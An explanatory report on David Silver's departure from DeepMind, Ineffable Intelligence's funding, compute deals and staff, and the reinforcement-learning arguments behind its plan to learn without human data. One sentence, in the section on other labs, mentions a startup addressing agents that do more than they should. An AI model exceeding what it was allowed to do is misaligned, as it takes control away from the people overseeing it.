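# David Silver's departure from DeepMind and the founding of Ineffable Intelligence

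## Why David Silver left DeepMind and what he set out to build

David Silver is a computer scientist who led research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on reinforcement learning, a way of training computer systems by trial and error. In January 2026 he left to run Ineffable Intelligence, a new London company that aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Several other companies have the same goal, but Silver's plan is unusual because it doesn't use human data. Developers of today's leading AI models start with such data, which includes the text, game records, demonstrations and ratings that people produce. In April 2026 investors put $1.1 billion into the company. The British Business Bank, one of those investors, describes the investment as the largest seed round (a company's first major round of outside funding)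 in European history.

### The departure

Silver spent his last months at DeepMind on sabbatical and never formally returned. Ineffable Intelligence was founded before he resigned, on 19 November 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, a profile based on the British company register, Companies House. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, established from the same register that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up the company and that Silver became a director only after leaving DeepMind. A company spokesperson told Kahn that Rose is a friend who helped get the business running, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Rose gave up significant control of the shares in February 2026 and his directorship in July. Perhaps for this reason, the two lead investors give different founding years, 2025 in Lightspeed's *Ineffable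 Intelligence* and 2026 in Sequoia's *Ineffable Intelligence*.

Silver became a director of Ineffable Intelligence on 16 January 2026. DeepMind told its staff that month that he was leaving, and the news became public on 30 January, when the business magazine Fortune published *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). The article cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge of Silver's plans. A DeepMind spokesperson confirmed the departure by email and called Silver's contributions "invaluable". Kahn could not reach Silver. Silver's personal web page already listed an Ineffable Intelligence email address, though it still described him as leading DeepMind's reinforcement learning team. He kept his professorship at University College London.

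The January report's only account of why Silver left comes from the unnamed person, who said Silver had told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder" of working on the hardest problems in AI, and that he regarded superintelligence as the biggest of them. That does not quite explain why he resigned, since DeepMind is also trying to build superintelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* points out that this has been the lifelong goal of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, and suggests that the two men probably disagree about how to build it. This is an inference, but it fits what Silver had been saying in public for most of a year.

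Silver studied computer science at Cambridge, where he befriended Hassabis, and then cofounded a video game company, Elixir Studios. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he recalled taking a year out from the industry and reading Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which led him to pursue a doctorate at the University of Alberta. He began it in 2004 under Sutton's supervision and worked on the board game Go. With Sylvain Gelly, he built MoGo, a champion program on the small nine-by-nine board. Accounts of when he joined DeepMind differ. Kahn counts him among the first employees in 2010, and Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says he was there "from day one". Shead is more exact in a 2016 profile, *David Silver*, writing that Silver consulted for DeepMind from its inception and joined full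 time in 2013. At DeepMind, according to the Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS*, he co-led the project to build a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, led AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and then chess and shogi, and co-led AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. He later worked on AlphaProof, a system for mathematical problems, and is one of many coauthors on the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of language models.

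### The stated aim, and who stated it

The company's mission is "to make first contact with superintelligence", according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Huang and Lin, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Index Ventures uses the same phrase, as does *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues for the investor EQT. The three firms are unlikely to have come up with it independently, so it is safe to treat the words as the company's own.

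According to Huang and Lin, Silver calls the system he wants to build a "superlearner". It would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from elementary motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would use no human data and never stop learning. Huang and Lin expect such a system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them, but they concede that the timeline is uncertain and the bet "genuinely contrarian".

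In a widely repeated phrase, Ineffable Intelligence is supposed to produce an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that would work out the basis of all knowledge for itself. The Decoder attributes these words to Silver, but its article draws on a Fortune report in which the unnamed person told Kahn that Silver had said them. The quotation is therefore second-hand, though it is probably accurate because its content agrees with what the investors published three months later.

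Silver's own public statements by then had been milder. On a podcast that DeepMind released in April 2025, he called large language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge. "We want to go beyond what humans know," he said, arguing that this would take a different type of method, in which AI systems work things out for themselves. The same month, he and Sutton published a paper calling for an "era of experience" in AI. In the podcast passage that Kahn quotes, Silver does not rule out starting from human text, whereas the investors' descriptions of the company exclude human data at every stage.

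Silver trusted trial and error long before he founded the company. In the Communications of the ACM interview, he described AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent errors in its judgement of certain positions. His team collected 100 such positions and tried many remedies. They eventually succeeded by adding nothing special and letting the learning process correct itself for longer, and AlphaZero came to judge all 100 correctly.

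### How reinforcement learning works

The learning system is called the *agent*. It acts in an *environment*, which can be a game, a simulation, a program that checks proofs, or the physical world. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. The situation changes and the cycle repeats. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that are followed by more reward. Kahn likens this to operant conditioning in psychology, and notes that the person who trains the system decides what earns a reward. The choice is easy in Go, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move before the end.

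An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a situation. In Silver's account of how AlphaGo began, his team asked whether a neural network could look at a pattern of stones and predict who would win, which is what a value function does, and whether it could identify a good move, which is what a policy does.

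"Total reward still to come" needs an exact meaning, because a reward may arrive now or a thousand steps from now. The usual definition is the *discounted return*. Write rₜ for the reward at the present step, rₜ₊₁ for the reward one step later, and so on, and let γ (gamma), the discount, be a number between 0 and 1. Then the return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 now. The value of a situation is the average return an agent would collect by starting there and following its policy.

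Suppose an agent can walk through three rooms, from A to B to C. It gets no reward for either move, and its action in C gives a reward of 1 and ends the exercise. With γ = 0.9, the value of C is 1, B is 0.9 and A is 0.81. Now add a button in A that gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and also ends the exercise. The agent does better to walk, since 0.81 is more than 0.5. If γ were 0.6, the value of walking from A would be only 0.36, and the agent should press the button.

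The agent does not know these values in advance. One standard way to learn them is to correct each estimate a little after every step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the current situation, V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. In the corridor without the button, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0, the first walk changes only the estimate for C, which rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the estimate for B rises to 0.225, half of 0.9 × 0.5. The estimate for A stays at 0 until the third walk, when it rises to about 0.10. After many more walks, the estimates for C, B and A settle near 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

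None of this starts until the agent has reached the reward once. In the corridor, it does so easily. But if reaching the reward took twenty correct choices in a row between two doors, with any wrong choice sending the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Board games offer a way round this through *self-play*, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Someone wins nearly every game, however badly both sides play, so the agent always has something to learn from. In other fields, the common remedy is human data, because an agent that first copies people who know the way begins close to the reward. Huang and Lin reasonably describe human data as a shortcut, and Ineffable Intelligence proposes to do without it in every field.

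### How developers make a large language model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, begins with the shortcut. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and, after the first five words, the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61 at 0.2 and falls to 0.11 at 0.9. At this stage the model has no environment to affect, and the right answer is always what the text's author wrote.

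Developers then train the model further, this time with reinforcement learning. The LLM is the agent, the text so far is its situation, and each new token is an action. For some of this training, the reward comes from people who compare or rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. For tasks with a checkable result, a program can supply the reward instead, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, or by running code against tests or a proof through a proof checker.

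According to Kahn, purists object to this recipe because LLMs depend on human knowledge twice, first through the text and then through the ratings, and human raters can be wrong. When AlphaGo played move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, expert commentators thought it was a mistake, and raters would presumably have marked it down. The argument is sound for ratings but much weaker for automatic checks, because a test suite passes any program that works, however strange it looks. For that part of LLM training, the purists can object only to the pretraining on human text.

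Silver and the developers of leading LLMs disagree over whether to start from human data. Both use reinforcement learning, and both can take rewards from something other than human opinion. For the LLM developers, pretraining gives a model the knowledge it needs to produce correct answers often enough to learn from them. Silver's backers think this reliance on human knowledge limits the model. According to Index Ventures, Ineffable's thesis is that "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself".

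Even the strict version of the plan needs people to choose the rewards and design the environments. Huang and Lin themselves write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". A good deal of human knowledge can reach the agent through those design choices, without any human text.

### Two claims in one bet

Silver is betting that LLMs alone will not reach superintelligence, and that an agent that learns from experience, without human data, will. Either claim could be true without the other.

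The first claim has more supporters. The Decoder places Silver in a growing group of prominent doubters that includes Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then left to found Core Automation. Tworek complains that current models do not keep learning from what they encounter, which one could try to fix without discarding the pretrained model. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still think LLMs can go a long way. The claim is only worth disputing if "LLMs" includes models that have had heavy reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. If "alone" means pretraining only, the claim is nearly trivial, since no leading developer stops there.

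The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first. LLMs could stop improving, but an agent that starts from nothing could stop sooner, and the answer might be a mixture of the two or a method nobody has tried. Silver's backers also differ in how strongly they state the second claim. Lightspeed says only that learning from experience "can eventually" produce knowledge now beyond human reach, which is a much weaker claim than superintelligence. Different evidence bears on each claim. An LLM that discovered things no person knew would count against the first but would not affect the second. To support the second, an agent without human data would have to succeed somewhere that lacks the fixed rules and clear winners of a board game.

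## Ineffable Intelligence's money, people and computing power

Ineffable Intelligence has plenty of money but has shown the public no results. In June 2026, The Next Web's article *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* described the company as having "no product, no revenue, and no public roadmap". As far as outsiders can tell, that was still true in early December, and the company had not published a research paper. For now, outsiders can judge it only by its investors, the computers it will use and the people it has hired.

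### The seed round

On 27 April 2026 the company announced a seed round of $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, led by Sequoia and Lightspeed. Sriramagiri and colleagues give the fullest list of the other backers: Index Ventures, Nvidia, Google, DST Global, the Wellcome Trust, Bond Capital, the British Business Bank, Flying Fish Partners, Evantic Capital, the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, their own firm EQT, and some unnamed "angels" (individuals who invest their own money). Most of these are venture capital firms. Wellcome is an exception, a charitable foundation that funds medical research.

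Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gives $5.1 billion as the "post-money" valuation in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), which means the figure includes the $1.1 billion raised. The investors therefore bought 1.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 21.6%, of the company. Muvija M, who reported the round for Reuters, does not specify whether the valuation is post-money or "pre-money", which excludes the new cash. If it were pre-money, the company would have been worth $6.2 billion after the round and the investors would have had only 17.7%.

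These terms are close to those the Financial Times reported in February, while the deal was still being negotiated. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, which summarises that report, Silver was then raising about $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $4 billion, which would have sold 20% of the company. The final pre-money valuation was also $4 billion ($5.1 billion minus $1.1 billion), so the company raised an extra $100 million at the same price. This is a little surprising, because the Financial Times also described fierce competition among investors, with Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang of Sequoia flying to London to meet Silver. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were all in talks in February, but Microsoft is not on the final list.

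The round was very large for Europe. Mistral, a French AI company cofounded by another former DeepMind employee, Arthur Mensch, raised €105 million in its own seed round in 2023.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of who paid what. Quartz (2026) repeats a report that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250 million, which would be 23% of the round and 4.9% of the company. According to GeekWire, Flying Fish, a Seattle venture firm with less than $250 million under management, wrote the first cheque about four months before the April announcement. That would have been around the end of December 2025, probably before Silver became a director.

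Investors could reasonably accept a valuation of $5.1 billion even if they thought the plan would probably fail. Suppose the company would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring the wait and dilution from later funding rounds, the chance of success would need to be just over 1% for an investor who bought the whole company for $5.1 billion to break even on average. The Next Web reckons that investors were paying for Silver's track record and the plausibility of his thesis, since the company had shipped nothing. The valuation is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can learn without human data.

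### What the British state put in

Two public bodies invested in the round. The government-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million through its subsidiary British Patient Capital, for about 0.4% of the company at the round's valuation. The Sovereign AI Fund separately invested an undisclosed amount. The UK government's press release, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, treats the figure as commercially sensitive but gives the fund's typical range as £1 million to £10 million.

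If the fund paid £10 million (roughly $13 million), the state's total would be about $33 million, or 3% of the round. The fund may have paid more, since the government says every company's circumstances differ. Still, it has only £500 million for all its work, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*. It had officially launched eleven days before it announced this investment.

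The state also offers help that other investors cannot. Sovereign AI (2026) says that it supports startups, "including Ineffable", with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. It is unclear how much computing time Ineffable will get. The government's press release lists six companies that will receive time on the AI Research Resource, the national supercomputer network, but Ineffable is not among them. The release instead lists Ineffable as a recipient of equity investment, along with Callosum, a company building AI infrastructure. Ineffable may have a separate arrangement, or it may not yet have taken up a general offer. Visas could matter more than computing time to Ineffable, which has a billion dollars for computers and wants to bring researchers to London.

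Ministers gave mainly national reasons for the investment. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wants Britain to be an "AI maker", not just an "AI taker", and the government calls domestic AI essential to national security and economic power. Josephine Kant, who runs the fund's venture investments, said founders as ambitious as Silver should never have to choose between their ambition and their home. George Mills of the British Business Bank spoke of helping strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

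A stake of this size will not by itself keep the company in Britain, and neither public investor has announced a condition that would. The two lead investors are American, as are the suppliers of the chips and the cloud service. Britain gets a head office and research staff in London, which is worth something but gives it less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests.

### Why learning from experience needs different hardware

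In May, a week after the round became public, Nvidia announced that its engineers would work with Ineffable's on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. The work starts on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware and will move to its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia gave no price or number of chips. It described the goal as understanding what hardware and software this kind of training will require, so the collaboration is more a research project than a supply contract.

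The two companies have a technical problem to solve. In pretraining, developers collect the text before they start. The model can make all the predictions for a 1,000-token passage at once, because the text already contains the right answer for each position. Developers can also queue the next passages, so the chips are seldom idle.

A reinforcement learning agent produces its data as it acts. It cannot choose its second action until the environment has responded to its first, so 1,000 actions in one environment take 1,000 consecutive passes through the neural network. Suppose the network occupies 20 gigabytes and a chip can read 5,000 gigabytes per second from its memory. Each pass requires the chip to read the whole network, which takes 4 milliseconds, so the 1,000 actions take at least 4 seconds. The arithmetic for each action takes much less than 4 milliseconds, so the chip spends most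 of its time waiting for data from memory. Engineers usually run many copies of the environment in parallel, so that the chip can read the network once and choose an action for every copy.

This loads the *interconnect*, the links between chips. In a common design, some chips run the agent and collect experience, while others use that experience to improve the network and then send the improved network back to the chips running the agent. If 100 groups of those chips each hold a 20-gigabyte copy, every full update delivers 2,000 gigabytes. Engineers can update less often, but then the agent gathers experience with an outdated policy, and the learning algorithm has to correct for the difference. Slow environments also leave expensive chips idle while they wait for the simulation.

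NVIDIA says all this puts pressure on "interconnect, memory bandwidth and serving" (running a network to get its outputs). LLM developers have the same problem in the reinforcement learning stage of training, but Ineffable has ruled out pretraining, so it would face the problem from the first day. NVIDIA also expects that the agent may need new kinds of network and new training algorithms, so Ineffable's engineers don't know exactly what they are designing for.

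### The Google Cloud agreement

On 16 June Ineffable agreed to rent computers from Google's cloud business. Google Cloud (2026) promises "one of the largest clusters of A5X". A5X is its name for machines built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) in one rack. Silver said his company had compared the available suppliers and found Google Cloud the best fit for reinforcement learning. Neither company published the number of GPUs, the price or the length of the agreement.

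Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* makes the agreement sound bigger than Google Cloud does. It describes one of the world's largest clusters of Vera Rubin GPUs, but Google Cloud was comparing only clusters of its own A5X product. It also calls Google the "exclusive" infrastructure partner, where Google Cloud's announcement says "preferred". Google Cloud's wording is the better guide because it is first-hand. A preferred partner gets most of the business but leaves the customer free to use other suppliers, whereas an exclusive deal would leave no obvious room for the British supercomputers that Sovereign AI has offered.

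Renting a large cluster could quickly use up the $1.1 billion seed round. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU per hour, running 10,000 GPUs all year would cost $438 million, about two fifths of the round. A large customer might pay much less, and Ineffable's cluster could be smaller or larger. Even so, because the company intends its agent to go on learning for years, it will probably have to raise more money long before it has a superlearner.

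Nvidia and Google both invest in Ineffable and supply it, so some of their investment will come back to them as revenue. If Nvidia did invest $250 million, Ineffable's spending at Google Cloud might eventually lead to $250 million in sales of Nvidia chips. If Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each dollar as gross profit, it would recover $150 million, and its 4.9% stake would have cost it $100 million. An investor that gets money back this way can accept a higher valuation than one with nothing to sell. This does not explain the $5.1 billion valuation, because lead investors normally negotiate the price, and Sequoia and Lightspeed sell Ineffable no hardware.

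Google's position is stranger, since it also owns DeepMind, which is pursuing the same goal. Google owns part of Ineffable and rents it computers, so it will profit if Silver is right, and it will lose only a small sum by its standards and still have Gemini if he is wrong. The arrangement is less comfortable for Ineffable, which will depend on a competitor's parent company for computing power, the resource its method uses most.

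### Who runs the company

Silver is chief executive. In September Kahn reported that six more people had joined as cofounders, after all six updated their LinkedIn profiles. The company confirmed the appointments and declined to say more.

| Cofounder | Responsibility at Ineffable | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | Reinforcement learning | Led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar at DeepMind; used AI to discover new learning algorithms |
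| Wojciech Czarnecki | Science team | Studied how several agents cooperate and compete at DeepMind, on AlphaStar and on capture-the-flag games in Quake III Arena |
| Chris Apps | "Mission acceleration" | Managed large research programmes at DeepMind, and before that technology programmes at Barclays and Deloitte |
| Lasse Espeholt | Computing, infrastructure and engineering strategy | Helped build Google's MetNet models for weather prediction |
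| Alexandre Laterre | Research engineering | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that BioNTech bought in 2023 |
| Heather Gorham | Computing, fundraising and operations | Partner at Flying Fish |

Oh, Czarnecki and Apps all worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The Next Web concludes in *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* that Silver is rebuilding a team from the years before DeepMind reorganised itself around Gemini, which is a fair reading of half the list. AlphaStar's developers first trained it on records of human games, so the connection is slightly awkward for a company that rejects human data. The other three appointments have more to do with building and paying for a very large training system, and two of the six cofounders have computing in their job descriptions.

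Gorham was still an investor, and had not yet joined the company, when she approached Silver in early 2024. She wanted to learn about new methods in reinforcement learning and to prepare in case he ever left DeepMind. Her firm then became his first backer, and she helped secure the agreement with Google Cloud.

Czarnecki's recent job history is somewhat unclear. The Next Web points out that Fortune described him in August as chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental, a month before it said he was at Ineffable. Either he moved twice within a year or one of the descriptions was out of date.

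None of the six founded the company in the ordinary sense. Geordie Rose, who registered it, calls himself a "founding advisor" on his web page and LinkedIn profile. The Next Web explains the title of cofounder as a form of pay that brings status and often shares, costs less than cash, and helps to attract the next recruit. This is a plausible guess about motives. The six arrived after investors had already valued the company, so they did not take the founder's usual risk of starting with nothing.

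Little is public about who can overrule Silver. In a profile from about May 2026, CorpSignals lists two directors and one owner. The directors were presumably Silver and Rose. If so, and if the company has appointed nobody since, Rose's resignation in July left Silver as the only director. The investors need not appear as owners, because British companies have to name only those who control them, usually by holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes, and all the investors in the seed round together bought less than that. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" before it invested but does not describe what Silver agreed to.

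### Researchers leaving DeepMind

Many senior people left DeepMind in 2026 after Silver did. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and the researchers Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left on the same afternoon in August, according to The Next Web. Demis Hassabis publicly wished Silver well and said this is how "thriving ecosystems" develop.

The best numbers on DeepMind's hiring come from Zeki Data, a British firm that analyses the market for researchers. Zeki gave them to Fortune, and The Next Web repeats them. In 2022 and 2023 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2025 and 2026 its share was 18.6%. In mid-2023 about twelve people joined DeepMind in such jobs for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 about two did.

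These figures show that DeepMind is losing its dominance, though it still hires more researchers than it loses. Its share of hiring would fall even if it recruited at a steady rate, because many other companies have grown. Zeki works from public information, so it misses some moves. Kahn writes only that the departures have contributed to a perception that DeepMind is struggling.

### Other new laboratories

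Kahn calls the AI companies that have appeared in the past two years "neolabs". Many are led by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several founders agree with Silver that today's LLMs lack something, but they disagree about what.

Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond current language models. Jerry Tworek of Core Automation thinks the main shortcoming of models is that they cannot keep learning from live data. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May 2026 for AI that improves itself, a goal close to Oh's research on learning algorithms. Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, introduced Metis Reasoning, a London company, in October. According to *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026), the company aims to address hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact)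 and agents that do more than they should. Graepel was also reportedly raising a large funding round.

Another group of former DeepMind researchers worked on Genie, a system that generates interactive virtual worlds. In *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, Dina (2026) reported in September that Index and Lightspeed were in talks to lead a round of up to $700 million for the group's company, Emulate. It works on *world models*, which are learned simulations that predict what will happen next. Both firms had invested in Ineffable less than five months earlier. They may see the two companies as complementary, since an agent that learns from experience needs an environment to learn in, or they may be spreading their bets. Investing in Ineffable doesn't require believing that only Silver's method will work.

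Richard Sutton, Silver's doctoral supervisor and coauthor on the "era of experience" paper, hopes to run a similar kind of agent on far less power. In July he left Keen Technologies, the company of the video game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Like Silver, they want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that they hope to run such an agent on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, gives the same figure and adds that the agent is meant to learn in real time. A single Blackwell GPU draws around 1,000 watts, and Silver has ordered a large cluster of its successors.

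In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton credits LLMs with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". His proposed cure builds on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units.

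Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is harder to reconcile with Ineffable's plan. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and needs constant correction from the world. Huang and Lin describe Silver's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", and NVIDIA expects models to learn through simulation. If Sutton and Javed are right, such an agent will master a simplified world and still have much to learn in the real one, however large its cluster. Silver could reply that a superlearner never stops learning and would keep correcting itself after leaving the simulator. That reply works only if what the agent learned in simulation gives it a useful start outside, which nobody has yet shown for an agent with no human data and such a general aim.

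## The argument for learning without human data

Silver published the case for his approach nine months before he left DeepMind. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is entering a period in which agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. The essay, written as a book chapter, contains arguments and sketches but no new experiments. Huang and Lin call it Ineffable Intelligence's "north star".

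In their essay, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, and they write that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning. Ineffable goes further and plans to use no human data. Even if the essay is right about experience, the company could be wrong to exclude human data.

### Why human data might run out

Silver and Sutton begin by arguing that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. The total amount of text in the world overstates the supply of useful data, because another algebra textbook won't improve a model that can already do algebra. They also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurements. This is their weakest premise, since developers may find ways to improve models further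 with the same text.

They also argue that a system cannot discover new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs by imitating people, because no existing text contains what nobody yet understands.

Experience, by contrast, is supposed to improve as the agent does. If an agent trains against a fixed opponent until it wins 99% of its games, each result is almost certain and carries only 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If the agent plays a copy of itself, it wins about half its games, and each result carries close to 1 bit however strong the agent becomes. Silver and Sutton expect any fixed method of generating artificial training data to fall behind, just as the fixed opponent does. They are right about games, but outside games the difficulty does not automatically rise with the agent's ability. A laboratory experiment does not become harder or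 more informative when the agent improves, so the agent or its developers must keep finding better experiments.

All this makes a good case for adding experience to human data, but it doesn't show that human data does any harm. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics and Silver and Sutton's main example, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. Ineffable's plan depends on the further assumption that an agent ends up worse if it starts from human data.

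### Four proposed changes

Silver and Sutton's first proposal is that agents should live in long *streams* of experience. When they wrote, an LLM typically answered a question and carried little or nothing over to the next conversation. They imagine a health agent that tracks a person's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device for months and revises its advice based on what works. Such an agent could accept a short-term setback for a long-term improvement. They allow the agent to adapt by any means, including by keeping information in its context (the text an LLM receives as input). Sutton has since taken a stricter position, objecting in his interview with Sequoia Capital that an LLM's weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training, never change while people use it.

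They also want agents to have *actions and observations* beyond conversation. A scientific agent might operate a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. This no longer separates Silver from LLM developers, whose models routinely run code and operate computers, although using them to control robotic arms is still less common.

The third change concerns *grounded rewards*, which measure an action's results rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. Suppose an agent invents a cake recipe. An expert who scores the recipe from reading it gives an ungrounded reward, and will mark down a strange but delicious recipe. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. People supply the reward in both cases, so grounding a reward does not remove humans from training. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that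 people are part of its experience.

An agent trained on a single grounded signal would make a poor general assistant, so they propose a reward that users can steer. A neural network would take the user's goal and the available measurements and output one number. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The agent would learn to raise this number, while the user's reported satisfaction would gradually change how the network calculates it. If the user got fitter but felt miserable, the network could give more weight to sleep and less to steps.

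Finally, Silver and Sutton want *reasoning* that is not limited to human language. LLMs learn to reason partly by copying human explanations, but Silver and Sutton think more efficient forms of thought "surely exist", perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities that don't correspond to words. They also think an agent should learn a model of the world and use it to plan. The health agent, for example, might predict how suggesting a local gym would affect someone's heart rate over the following months.

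Their best argument for this last change is historical. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing it against the world, and an agent that could not do the same would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The example supports experiments, but it is awkward for a company that rejects human data, because the physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had all learned it first, and knowing exactly what it predicted helped them see where it failed.

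### "Reward is enough"

The essay builds on *Reward is enough* (2021), a bolder paper that Silver and Sutton wrote with two DeepMind colleagues, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The paper proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in its environment. Its example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody needs to set perception, memory or social skill as separate goals, because the squirrel needs them all to eat.

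Even an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, build vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may matter little if the environment is complex enough.

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents, placed in complex environments and left to learn by trial and error, will in practice become generally intelligent. The squirrel example shows only that the best behaviour in a rich world requires many abilities, and an agent may never find it. The pebble collector could learn to walk along the nearest beach and stop improving there, because every small change to its routine brings in fewer pebbles. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.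 Ineffable is betting on the conjecture, so it needs much more to be true than the hypothesis alone.

Some critics found the hypothesis too loose to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint has some force, since almost any behaviour maximises some reward if one chooses the reward afterwards. Silver and colleagues recognise this problem and say they mean something stronger, that *simple* rewards will produce intelligence without anyone tailoring them to it. This stronger claim can be tested, but only by building the agent.

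In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to using a *scalar* reward, a single number, when people and animals pursue several conflicting goals. They argue for a *vector* reward, a list with one number for each goal. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals, but weighted sums can miss good compromises.

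Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the routes are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. An owner who wants neither score to be terrible would choose the third route, but no choice of w leads the robot to take it, because one of the first two is always worth at least 5.

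This example is a problem for weighted sums but not for scalar rewards in general. The developer could set the reward to the lower of the two scores, and the robot would take the third route. Vamplew and colleagues' better argument is that a robot that has seen only the combined score must learn again if its owner becomes more cautious, because it has not learned how each route scores on safety. A robot that tracked both scores could switch at once. Silver and colleagues might answer that a capable agent, learning from everything it observes, would notice which routes cause accidents even if its reward did not list them.

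The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and basic language. They also accept that an agent might develop internal rewards of its own, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they think it is more practical to design several rewards from the start. Silver and Sutton's steerable reward of 2025 is somewhat closer to this approach because it draws on many signals, but it still combines them into one number, and Silver and Sutton do not cite the criticism.

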